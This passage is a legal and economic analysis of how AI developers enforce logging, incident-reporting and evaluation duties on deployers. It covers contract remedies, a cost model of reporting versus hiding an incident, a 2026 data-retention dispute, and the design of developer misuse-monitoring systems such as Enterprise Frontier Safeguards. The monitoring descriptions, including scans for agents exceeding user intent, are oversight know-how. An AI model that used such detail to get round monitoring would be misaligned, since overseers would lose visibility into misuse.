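The developer will usually have to rely on an outsider for evidence of a breach. The agricultural company Monsanto had the same problem with farmers who grew its soybeans, which were genetically modified to survive a weedkiller. The farmers promised not to replant seed from their harvest, but Monsanto could not watch every farm. Homan McFarling, a Mississippi farmer, broke the promise and sent his saved seed to another business for cleaning. Monsanto had samples taken there and tested at a university, according to *Monsanto Company v. Homan McFarling* (2004), a ruling by the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that hears patent cases.

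The hospital is the closest equivalent to the seed cleaner, because it knows about the injury and may complain to the developer directly. A patient's lawsuit or a former employee could also reveal what happened. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes reports of injuries involving medical devices, but a report that names the firm's product might not mention the model inside it. A laboratory could identify Monsanto's gene by testing beans, but testing the model would not reveal that a hospital in Germany had admitted a patient to intensive care.

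A developer that suspects a breach can question the deployer if its contract allows that, or evaluate the product under part (c) of the sample clause. Part (a) does not require the deployer to hand over its logs, so the developer may need a court or an arbitrator to get them. Anthropic's customers outside Europe agree to arbitrate under the rules of JAMS, a US arbitration company. Those rules require the parties to exchange relevant documents and normally let each side question one witness under oath.

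The firm could delete its logs during the delay, because Anthropic's terms require 45 days of attempted settlement before arbitration and the sample clause makes the firm keep its logs for only 30. The developer should therefore demand in writing, on the first day, that the firm preserve them. In the United States, anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant evidence, and a court can punish those who destroy it. Kem Ralph, another farmer whom Monsanto sued, burned seed that a court had ordered him to keep. The trial court treated his liability as established, and the Federal Circuit upheld the sanction.

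### Suspension and termination

Cutting off access is the quickest remedy and doesn't require going to court. Anthropic can suspend a customer it reasonably believes is in breach, and it can end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. Its right to terminate for a material breach adds little, since that also takes 30 days and the customer can prevent it by fixing the breach.

OpenAI's older Business Terms gave deployers more security because OpenAI had no general right to terminate without a reason. But it could suspend or terminate to prevent a credible risk of harm to a third party, and an unreported fault in medical software might well qualify. It could also do so for repeated or material violations of its policies. In both cases, OpenAI first had to make reasonable efforts to warn the customer and give them a chance to resolve the issue.

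If the developer must show a material breach, a small gap in the logs will rarely be enough. In *Schuler v Wickman* (1974), a distributor had promised to visit six car manufacturers every week, or about 1,500 visits over the life of the contract. The contract called this duty a "condition", a word that in English law often allows termination for any breach. The House of Lords refused to give it that meaning, because a single missed visit would then have allowed the other party to end the contract. Deliberately hiding a patient's injury is much more likely to be material, since the developer could no longer trust the deployer's other reports.

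It is less clear how a deployer can fix such a breach. The deployer can send a late report, but it can't recreate logs that it has deleted. Lord Reid suggested in *Schuler* that remedying a breach may mean only putting things right for the future. If so, the deployer could keep its contract by switching logging back on.

*Good faith* limits how a developer judges whether a deployer has breached more than it limits the developer's right to end the contract. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), an engineer disappeared from an oil tanker, and his employer refused to pay his widow a death benefit because it had concluded that he killed himself. The UK Supreme Court ruled for the widow because the employer's evidence was too weak for such a serious conclusion. A developer that suspended a deployer over one anonymous tip, without asking the deployer about it, could face the same criticism. But in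 *TAQA Bratani v RockRose* (2020), the High Court declined to apply this kind of review to a plain contractual right to remove the operator of an oil field. California's decision in *Carma* supports the same approach, so a developer with doubtful evidence is safer ending the contract on notice than alleging a breach.

A developer that suspends service without a valid ground is itself in breach of contract. Anthropic's terms exclude liability for losses caused by a "Service Suspension", but they define that phrase as a suspension on one of the listed grounds. A customer could argue that the exclusion does not cover a suspension for which Anthropic had no reasonable basis. Even if that argument succeeded, the general limits on liability would rule out lost profits and cap the claim at 12 months' fees. The sample firm could lose far more than $400,000 if its hospitals left.

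The firm would therefore want its access back more than damages, and a low liability cap can help it get an injunction. In *AB v CD* (2014), a company that marketed an online trading platform wanted to stop the platform's owner from ending its licence. The contract excluded liability for lost profits. The English Court of Appeal held that this was a reason to grant an injunction, since damages under the contract would not cover the company's full loss.

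In a US dispute, Fastcase, which licenses legal data, terminated its contract with the AI company Alexi and sued it for breach. According to the law firm Proskauer, Alexi responded in December 2025 by asking for an emergency order to keep its access while the case continued. A deployer in Alexi's position has to persuade a judge within days that it is likely to win.

A suspension can also strengthen the developer's later claims. Under the federal anti-hacking statute, a user who returns through fake accounts after a company revokes their access may be accessing its computers without authorisation. Courts have accepted this theory, according to *License to Distill*, an analysis by Variant, an investment firm that favours distillation. The company must also show at least $5,000 in loss, and courts disagree about what counts.

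### Damages for a missing log or a late report

A missing log rarely causes a loss that damages could cover, but a late report may. Suppose the firm reports the omitted allergy three weeks late, and in the meantime the same fault injures a patient at another company's hospital. The developer could claim what it paid that patient and any fine from a regulator. But the developer would have to prove that the fault was in the model and that it could have found and fixed the fault within those three weeks. If the firm had also deleted its logs, the best evidence on both points might be gone.

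Some claims fail because the developer identifies the wrong loss. Variant points out that the judge in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data. He still dismissed the contract claim because the only damage X alleged came from the copying and sale of data, which he considered a copyright matter. A developer would similarly have to show a loss caused by the missing log or late report itself. If it cannot, California law allows a court to award a token sum.

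English courts sometimes award the price the parties would reasonably have agreed for releasing the defendant from its promise. In *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), the UK Supreme Court limited such awards to breaches that deprive the claimant of a valuable asset it controlled, such as intellectual property or confidential information. A developer that never receives an incident report would struggle to argue that it has lost an asset of that kind.

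A liability cap may reduce the claim further. Anthropic's cap limits the customer's liability as well as Anthropic's, and its only stated exception is for indemnities. OpenAI's older terms also lifted the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, so a firm that deliberately hid an injury could have faced an uncapped claim.

In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury but can limit them for a breach of contract, even a deliberate one, that violates no separate legal duty. Anthropic's cap would probably apply to the sample firm's silence, but it might not apply to a lie in reply to a direct question, because fraud violates a separate duty.

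Indemnities can be worth much more. Under Anthropic's terms, customers must cover third-party claims related to their inputs or to use that violates certain rules, and no cap applies. If the injured patient sued Anthropic, Anthropic could argue that the claim related to the firm's inputs because the prompt contained the patient's record. It would not have to prove that the firm reported late. The firm's duty to indemnify would shrink to the extent that Anthropic's breach or unlawful conduct caused the claim.

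### Agreed sums and the 120-times clause

A developer can avoid proving its loss by writing a fixed sum into the contract, but courts refuse to enforce the sum if it is a penalty. In the leading English decision, *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether the consequence of the breach was out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance. The decision covered two cases, and the court upheld the term in each. In one, a businessman who had sold his advertising company forfeited later instalments of the price because he competed with the buyer. In the other, a driver owed £85 for overstaying in a free car park.

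This test suits access conditions quite well. The car park's operator lost nothing when one driver overstayed, but it had a legitimate interest in freeing up spaces. A developer could similarly claim a legitimate interest in hearing about dangerous faults, whether or not a particular late report causes it any loss. But Anthropic's customers in England contract under Irish law, and Irish courts still apply an older test of whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the loss.

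American courts also focus on loss. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a sum fixed in the contract as damages must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. California's Civil Code is more favourable to the developer in contracts between businesses, because it treats the sum as valid unless the deployer proves it was unreasonable when the contract was made.

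In Monsanto's dispute with McFarling, a standard contract survived a general challenge to its fairness, but its penalty clause failed. McFarling bought 1,000 bags of seed in 1998 and signed Monsanto's standard Technology Agreement. He replanted saved seed in 1999 and 2000. In the first appeal, the Federal Circuit (2002) upheld an injunction that stopped him from planting any more.

The argument about unequal bargaining in that appeal concerned a clause that made McFarling defend the case in Missouri. Judge Clevenger, dissenting, called the agreement an *adhesion contract*, a standard form that the weaker party has to take or leave. Monsanto had billions of dollars in assets, and McFarling was reportedly worth $75,000. More than 200 companies sold the modified soybeans, but all of them had to use Monsanto's agreement. The majority answered in a footnote that courts often enforce standard forms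 that nobody negotiated, and that McFarling had signed directly below a statement that he had read and understood the terms. Kaiser, in *Take It or Leave It*, criticises this approach as too formal and proposes that courts weigh several factors instead. The ruling discourages a deployer from arguing that it lacked bargaining power, but it concerns only where Monsanto could sue.

McFarling had more success challenging the damages. The agreement set them at 120 times the licence fee of $6.50 a bag. The trial court applied that formula to the 1,000 bags he had bought and awarded Monsanto $780,000. In the second appeal, the Federal Circuit held that the clause was an unenforceable penalty under Missouri law.

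The multiplier had apparently come from an earlier contract for cotton, which yields about 120 seeds for each one planted, while soybeans yield about 36. The clause also applied the same formula to farmers who replanted seed on their own land and farmers who sold it to others, although selling does more damage and is harder to trace. Monsanto argued that farmers who escaped detection would gain an advantage and encourage others to cheat. The court replied that this argument concerned deterrence, while the purpose of contract damages is compensation.

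A developer would make the same mistake if it set a single sum of $100,000 for any breach of the sample clause, because the deployer would owe as much for a missing day of logs as for concealing a death. Separate sums for each duty would be easier to defend, though for part (a) it is hard to think of a substantial sum that would be a reasonable forecast of the loss.

After the second appeal, Monsanto dropped its contract claim and won damages on one of its patents instead. A jury valued a licence to replant at $40 a bag, or about $375,000 in total, and the Federal Circuit upheld the award in *Monsanto Company v. Homan McFarling* (2007). In Ralph's case too, the court found the contract damages excessive but left the patent award in place.

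The comparison with AI is weakest here. A developer that hosts its own model may have no intellectual property claim against a deployer that fails to report, for the reasons Henderson and Lemley give about copyright. McFarling also avoided paying for seed, so the jury could put a price on what he had taken, whereas a deployer that hides an incident has already paid for every request it sent.

### Orders to keep logs or admit an evaluator

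A court can order a deployer to perform its promise if money would be an inadequate remedy, which is easier for the developer to show when its loss is hard to prove. But judges want the terms of an order to be precise. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll* (1998), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket stay open for the rest of its lease, partly because a court might have had to supervise the business for years. It distinguished this from an order to achieve a particular result. An order to preserve last month's logs would be easier to write and check than an order to maintain good logs for the next two years, which would invite repeated arguments about whether the logs were good enough.

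Part (c) of the sample clause would be difficult to enforce in this way because it does not specify what the evaluator may see. In *118 Data Resource v IDS Data Services* (2014), the owner of a business database had a right to enter a licensee's premises and check that it was following the licence. The High Court refused to enforce this right without a full trial, partly because the clause gave too little detail about what the owner could inspect. A judge might be even more careful about a system that contains patients' records.

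Software companies rarely need such an order, because they can threaten to end the licence. In 2015 Oracle audited the large food company Mars, which used its database software. Mars handed over more than 230,000 pages of documents, but Oracle also wanted information about servers that, according to Mars, did not run Oracle software. Oracle then threatened to end the licence. Mars considered the audit excessive and asked a Californian court to stop Oracle, and the two companies settled about two months later without a ruling.

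Software companies audit their customers because they may recover unpaid fees. In *SAP v Diageo* (2017), SAP claimed about £54.5 million in extra fees because the drinks company's staff and customers had used its software indirectly, through another program. The High Court held that SAP was entitled to additional fees. An audit of incident reports would not reveal unpaid fees, so a developer has less reason to pay for one. However, a developer that hosts its model can switch off a deployer's access, whereas most business software at the time of the SAP case ran on the customer's own machines and would have kept working after the licence ended.

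The arbitration clause also affects which orders a developer can obtain. Anthropic's clause lets both sides seek equitable relief, which includes injunctions, so Anthropic could ask a court to protect the firm's logs without waiting 45 days. OpenAI's older terms required up to 60 days of informal talks and had a narrower exception, for orders to stop unauthorised use, abuse of the service or infringement of intellectual property. A firm's refusal to admit an evaluator does not clearly fall under that exception. An arbitrator could order the firm to admit the evaluator, but the developer would need a court to enforce the order if the firm ignored it.

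### What developers have enforced so far

Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that developers had enforced their terms only by suspending some accounts, and that none had sought money or an injunction. Their finding covers restrictions on using models and outputs, but it is at least as likely to be true of logging and reporting duties.

A lawsuit by Microsoft comes closest to contradicting it. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had allegedly used stolen customer credentials to access its Azure OpenAI Service and make sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) emphasises that its terms of use prohibit this. The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, according to Neowin's *Microsoft cracks down on global cybercrime network, Storm-2139, exploiting generative AI*.

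But Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) contains no claim for breach of contract. It relies on laws against hacking, organised crime, trademark misuse and bypassing copyright protection, and on claims that the defendants interfered with Microsoft's property and contracts. The defendants were alleged intruders, not deployers that had broken a promise. So the case shows that a company can quickly get an injunction against people who misuse an AI service, but it doesn't show that the company's terms would have been enough.

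Anthropic's accusations of distillation do concern its terms, but they are not lawsuits. Variant suggests why Anthropic might hesitate to sue. Anthropic's strongest claims are against companies that used fake accounts and are in countries unlikely to enforce an American judgment. Reddit is also suing Anthropic, alleging that it copied posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement. Anthropic argued in that case that copyright law displaced Reddit's contract claims, so it would be awkward to argue the opposite about its own terms. Neither obstacle would matter much in a claim against the sample firm, which has used its real name and does business in California.

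As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have sued a deployer over missing logs, an unreported incident or a refused evaluation. This is only weak evidence that such duties are unenforceable. Arbitration is usually private, so a dispute under Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms could end without becoming public. Large developers' standard terms also contain few of these duties, so deployers have few to breach.

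### When reporting costs less than hiding

A deployer that expects no lawsuit may still report an incident if it fears losing access. The calculation below compares the two choices for the sample firm after the hospital tells it about the allergy. It uses invented figures and assumes the firm cares only about its expected costs.

- *Reporting* costs $60,000. This consists of $15,000 for staff and lawyers, $25,000 for answering the developer's follow-up questions, and $20,000 for a 5% risk of a suspension that would cost $400,000.
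- *Hiding* costs nothing if the developer never finds out. If it does, the firm pays the same $60,000 plus a sanction.

If reporting an incident costs *R*, the sanction for hiding it is *S* and the chance of detection is *p*, then hiding it has an expected cost of *p* × (*R* + *S*). Reporting is therefore cheaper when *p* is greater than *R* ÷ (*R* + *S*).

| Sanction if the developer finds out | Expected cost of hiding at 2% detection | At 10% | At 30% | At 60% | Reporting is cheaper above |
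|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token damages ($0) | $1,200 | $6,000 | $18,000 | $36,000 | Never |
| Agreed sum of $50,000 | $2,200 | $11,000 | $33,000 | $66,000 | 55% |
| Damages up to the cap ($400,000) | $9,200 | $46,000 | $138,000 | $276,000 | 13% |
| Termination ($2 million in lost income and switching costs) | $41,200 | $206,000 | $618,000 | $1,236,000 | 3% |

Most lawsuits over a late report would realistically yield only token damages, and in that case hiding an incident always costs the firm less than reporting it. The threat of termination makes reporting the better choice at a detection rate of only 3%, provided the firm believes the developer would carry it out. A developer may not want to shut down software that hospitals depend on, or lose a customer that pays $400,000 a year. If the firm thinks the developer would terminate in only one case out of four, the threshold rises to about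 11%.

The developer can also discourage reports by punishing the firms that make them. If reporting carried a 10% risk of termination, its expected cost would rise by $200,000. Even if the developer always terminated firms it caught hiding an incident, reporting would then be cheaper than hiding the incident only if the detection rate were above about 13%, more than four times the original threshold.

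A legal duty to report the injury to someone else, by contrast, strengthens the firm's incentive to tell the developer. If the firm must already report to the German authority, it has done much of the work, and telling the developer as well might cost only $20,000 more. Damages at the cap would then be enough to deter a breach if the developer had about a 5% chance of detecting it. The authority's investigation would also make detection more likely.

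Nobody has published the detection rate, and for an injury inside a hospital it could easily be below 10%. If it were 5% and reporting cost the original $60,000, the sanction would have to exceed $1.14 million to make reporting cheaper than staying silent. A developer that put this sum in its contract would be increasing the penalty to make up for breaches it never discovers, which is very close to the argument that Monsanto lost. An English court might accept that purpose but could still find the sum out of all proportion for a firm that pays $400,000 a year.

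The calculation leaves out the strongest reason to report, which is to avoid another injury and another claim. If the fault is in the model, the developer may be the only company that can fix it. A firm that takes this into account might report even without a sanction, provided it expects the developer to help.

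## How much power deployers have to refuse

A deployer that refuses a condition before signing needs no legal defence against it later. Its power to refuse depends on what each side would do without a deal, which Fisher and Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981) calls the *best alternative to a negotiated agreement*. A deployer will normally accept any condition that is less burdensome than moving to its best alternative. A developer will drop a condition only if losing the customer would be worse, and it also has to consider that other customers would then ask for the same concession.

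### The alternatives to signing

A deployer that dislikes a condition can often find another developer that doesn't impose it, because several companies sell frontier models and their terms differ. But switching takes time and money, and the amount can be trivial for an office assistant or very large for medical software.

Switching to an older model from the same developer takes much less work, and Anthropic's retention rule allowed this. Anthropic also said it would not apply the rule to the latest version of its Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. But switching models only helps when the developer applies the condition only to particular models. The sample clause is in the developer's standard terms, so it would cover the firm's use of every model the developer sells.

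A deployer can also run an open-weight model on its own servers, where no developer sees the traffic. Nvidia can do this easily because it makes both the chips and a family of models, Nemotron. A firm with 60 employees would have to rent the hardware and hire someone to maintain it. The last alternative is to do without a model, which a bank that wants to summarise internal memos could do, but a firm that has built its product on one probably could not.

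If a deployer refuses the conditions, the developer can usually sell the same computing capacity to someone else. When demand exceeds capacity, losing a small customer may cost the developer almost nothing.

### The retention dispute, June to November 2026

Anthropic's 30-day rule is the best-documented case of deployers resisting an access condition. It took effect on June 9, with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. InfoQ (2026) reported that Amazon Bedrock customers at first had to switch on a setting that shared their data with the model's provider. On June 12 Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export-control directive. The models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Customers could not use the models for almost three weeks, which makes it harder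 to tell how many stayed away because of the rule.

Microsoft reacted within two days by limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the policy, but it did not ban the model, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026). Microsoft is not a typical dissatisfied customer, however, because it resells Claude and was already cancelling its developers' Claude Code licences in favour of its own GitHub Copilot.

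*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, but does not say how many. Its one named example is the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning. The foundation would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions.

In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that its retention rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. But it called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

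About a week later, on August 19, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention to eligible business customers. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding misuse across related requests without letting OpenAI staff read them. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some risks become visible only across several requests.

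The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was developing its own system. Anthropic announced it on September 1 as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until EFS was ready.

On September 14, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that large companies were still demanding guarantees from Anthropic or cutting back their use of its models. According to Reuters' summary, Palantir wanted an irrevocable promise of zero data retention before it would offer Anthropic's models through its own software. Nvidia used Anthropic's models only for less sensitive tasks and relied on Nemotron for internal work. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton had barred staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work.

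These accounts come from unnamed sources. Besides objecting to retention, the companies feared that developers would learn from their intellectual property. Anthropic and OpenAI say they do not train on business customers' data by default. But they do collect metadata about use, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* notes that little is known about what it contains.

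Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23. Two days later, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the company was testing Private Inference, which handles prompts in isolated hardware so that OpenAI cannot see them even during processing. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that Private Safety Processing had been rolling out since September to only a small group of companies.

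### How the two designs work

| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where prompts and outputs sit | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's own cloud storage | On systems the customer controls, or in a planned option, with OpenAI |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The company storing the data; some customers can add their own | The customer | The customer, if OpenAI stores the data |
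| How long the data stay | 30 days, or longer if flagged | 30 days | Not disclosed |
| What the software scans | All retained prompts and outputs | A rolling window of traffic | Related interactions |
| Who receives alerts | The company running the monitoring | The customer, with a more limited alert to Anthropic | The customer, with the category and severity to OpenAI |
| Which people may read the content | Approved reviewers at Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer's reviewers | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it |

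With EFS, after the model answers a request as usual, the system moves the prompt and output to the customer's storage and deletes its temporary copies. The stored record can also include the model's reasoning. According to Metz, Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, does occasional 15-minute scans of the data. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen login details, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.

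If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". This contains the category of harm, the case's status and the reference numbers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses (Abdullahi, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leave its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

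Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) explains that the system writes the stored records in a protected format that the customer's own staff cannot read directly. A customer may therefore need separate, readable logs to find out what a flagged transcript was about, so adopting EFS may not satisfy part (a) of the sample clause. On Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers only requests through the main programming interface and does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents.

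Private Safety Processing also relies on automated scans and customer-controlled data, but OpenAI is more explicit about enforcement. It uses the category and severity of an alert to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can investigate the alert on its own systems and choose what to show OpenAI if it appeals. But to regain access, a hospital that OpenAI suspended by mistake might have to reveal the records it had kept private. The one exception to the rule against human review is that OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

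In both systems, the developer's employees cannot read the content, but software must still be able to. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that this guarantee is weaker than it sounds and notes that, as of August, neither company had published an independent audit. A customer that keeps 30 days of prompts in its own storage also takes on a risk, because a court could order it to preserve them. In the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said this did not affect customers with zero retention because it had none of their data to preserve.

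### What customers won, and why Anthropic moved

Customers won custody of the data and control over human review. Both mattered a good deal to regulated businesses, which would otherwise have had to add Anthropic to their list of trusted data vendors, notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Many of these businesses also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports, and their own staff are already cleared to see them.

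Customers must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, and automated software scans them. Anthropic still receives an alert, and its usage policy and real-time filters continue to apply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) pointed out that customers also have to staff the alert queue. It also noted that Anthropic had argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing why that should be 30 days. So customers negotiated over who holds the logs, but apparently not over how long to keep them.

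This is a clear improvement on the June 9 rule, but customers have still accepted a new condition, because in May they could use Anthropic's best model with nothing stored anywhere.

OpenAI's offer probably affected the timing and terms of Anthropic's transition more than the decision to change course. Anthropic announced EFS 13 days after the offer, but eight members of an organisation that represents the largest US banks and other critical companies had spent months working on the design with Anthropic, so the work must have begun before August 19. The risk report also shows that Anthropic was worried about losing business before OpenAI had announced anything. Without a rival selling zero retention immediately, however, Anthropic would have had less reason to grant it during the transition.

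The banks were also in a strong position because a customer whose regulator or clients forbid a condition cannot agree to it, so a developer that insists loses the sale, whereas a customer that merely dislikes the condition may be bluffing. Regulated customers would therefore probably have obtained something like EFS even if OpenAI had copied Anthropic's rule. Anthropic's stock market listing in November gave it another motive to keep large customers, although there is no direct evidence that the listing influenced the decision.

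The temporary exemption also weakens Anthropic's claim that retention was essential, because Anthropic was willing to go without it for several months for customers it had approved. Anthropic could reply that established companies are less likely to carry out attacks, but it had cited the theft of business customers' credentials as a reason for monitoring, and established companies' credentials can be stolen too.

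### Who qualifies, and what small firms get

Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. It had reported over 300,000 business customers in September 2025. If that number has not fallen and "more than 100" means no more than 150, Anthropic consulted fewer than 1 in 2,000 of them.

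Smaller firms can apply, but Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that filling in the form does not guarantee access. Anthropic does not appear to have published its criteria. The temporary exemption's rules are narrower and mainly cover a customer's own internal applications.

A firm that does not qualify for zero retention has to accept AWS's usual retention and review if it uses Fable 5.1 on Bedrock. Firms that do qualify get zero retention only through December 31, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. After that, AWS will retain all traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, and AWS plans to offer customer-controlled keys and storage as options. The sample firm should not promise a hospital zero retention beyond that date.

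Small firms may still benefit from what the banks negotiated. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS and wants to make it broadly available, so a small firm could get the same protection without having influenced it. Schwartz and Wilde made a general version of this argument in 1979, suggesting that if enough buyers compare terms, sellers have to offer good terms to everyone because they cannot tell the careful buyers from the rest. But a developer that screens applicants can tell them apart, so it can give the concession to customers who would otherwise leave and keep the stricter rule for the rest.

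Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how often deployers negotiate AI terms. Newman and Sawicki excluded several business products from their study because the sellers rely heavily on private documents. This suggests that negotiation is common for those products, but it doesn't show how often it succeeds. The nearest substitute is *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (2012), a study of cloud computing for which Hon, Millard and Walden interviewed providers, customers and advisers. They found that customers most often sought changes to terms on liability, service levels, security and privacy, exit, the provider's power to change the service, and intellectual property. Large customers, especially governments and financial institutions, had the most success. The study was qualitative, so it gives no success rate, and it predates today's AI market by more than a decade, but the pattern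 it found closely matches the retention dispute.

### Government buyers

The US federal government can obtain terms that even a large bank might not, partly because some of them come from procurement rules rather than negotiation. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the schedule contracts through which agencies buy commercial software. Its standard wording has long barred suppliers from unilaterally suspending an agency, forcing it into arbitration, or materially changing the terms without its agreement. These rules protect agencies regardless of size. A developer would need the government's signature to add the sample clause to such a contract partway through.

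Procurement rules removed much of the developer's power to act alone, but Anthropic's terms for sales through Carahsoft kept one of the access conditions, which required government customers to answer reasonable questions about their use. Agencies can also get a product that sends the developer less data. Anthropic says Claude for Government does not contact the company's telemetry servers, which collect information about how software is running.

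Developers have been eager for federal agencies' business. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year's access for $1. At that price, an agency's leverage comes from its reputation, the larger contracts that may follow, and its power to regulate the seller, rather than from its fees.

In March 2026 GSA proposed an AI clause that would strengthen the government's position further. It would let agencies use a model for any lawful government purpose, forbid contractors from training on government data, and override conflicting commercial terms. It would also require contractors to report incidents to the government, whereas part (b) of the sample clause makes the customer report to the developer. The proposed clause would bind a contractor only once GSA had put it into the contract.

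### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned limits on use, not logging or reporting. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In late February 2026 President Trump ordered the government to stop working with Anthropic, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said military contractors could no longer do business with the company.

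Even the government could not easily stop using Claude. Palantir's Maven software, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* cited people at Palantir as saying that language models usually make up only about 10% to 20% of one of the company's customised applications. A similar share would not mean that another deployer could switch cheaply, because the rest of its software may depend on how one model behaves.

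The Pentagon then improved its alternatives. On May 1 it announced agreements with AWS, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX to use their AI on classified networks. It said the agreements would prevent "AI vendor lock", according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*.

It had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the courts have disagreed about whether that was lawful. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the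 full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute shows that a developer may give up its most powerful customer rather than a condition it cares about. Anthropic compromised with the banks over where logs are stored because it could still monitor for misuse, but it evidently saw no similar compromise on weapons and surveillance. The dispute also shows that government has far more power than other buyers. A hospital that rejects a developer's terms can buy from another developer, but it cannot tell the first developer's other customers to leave.

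The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A developer that can monitor a deployer, block its requests or send in an evaluator also has influence over a system the deployer depends on. Security-minded buyers could cite the ruling when they ask a developer to give up such powers, although it concerned a government designation, not the fairness of a contract.

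### What the sample firm can do

The health-software firm spends $400,000 a year, has already built its product and has no regulator supporting it in negotiations. The figures below are invented but plausible. Logging and reporting cost $10,000 a year. Each evaluation costs $40,000 in staff time, legal advice and a test copy of the product. Testing another model takes four months and costs $300,000.

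| Option | Extra cost in the first year | Extra cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the whole clause | $90,000 | $270,000 |
| Persuade the developer to drop part (c) | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| Move to a developer with no such clause | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Run an open-weight model on rented servers | $450,000 | $750,000 |
| Withdraw the product | More than $2 million | More than $2 million |

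The open-weight figure assumes two servers with eight AI chips each, rented at $2.50 per chip per hour. Running them all year would cost 16 × $2.50 × 8,760, or about $350,000. An engineer to maintain them might cost another $200,000, and the firm would save the $400,000 it now pays for the frontier model. The extra cost would therefore be about $150,000 a year, plus the initial testing. The result would also depend on whether an open-weight model summarised patients' records well enough.

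On these figures, the firm should ask the developer to drop part (c) and accept the clause if the developer refuses. Asking costs about $5,000 in legal fees and would save $240,000 over three years if it succeeded, so it is worth trying even with a 3% chance of success. The chance is perhaps 10% for removing part (c) and 30% for reasonable limits, such as advance notice, confidentiality and a ban on using competitors as evaluators. Asking also helps the firm if it later relies on Article 13 of the EU Data Act, which protects only businesses that tried to negotiate.

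Suppose a German hospital that pays the firm $250,000 a year refuses to let a stranger evaluate software that handles its patients' records. Accepting the clause would then cost the firm $340,000 in the first year, more than moving to another developer. The firm should show the developer the hospital's written refusal as evidence that, as with the banks' rules, its objection is more than a preference. The firm could also ask its reseller to raise the point, since the reseller spends far more with the developer and may have heard the same complaint from others.

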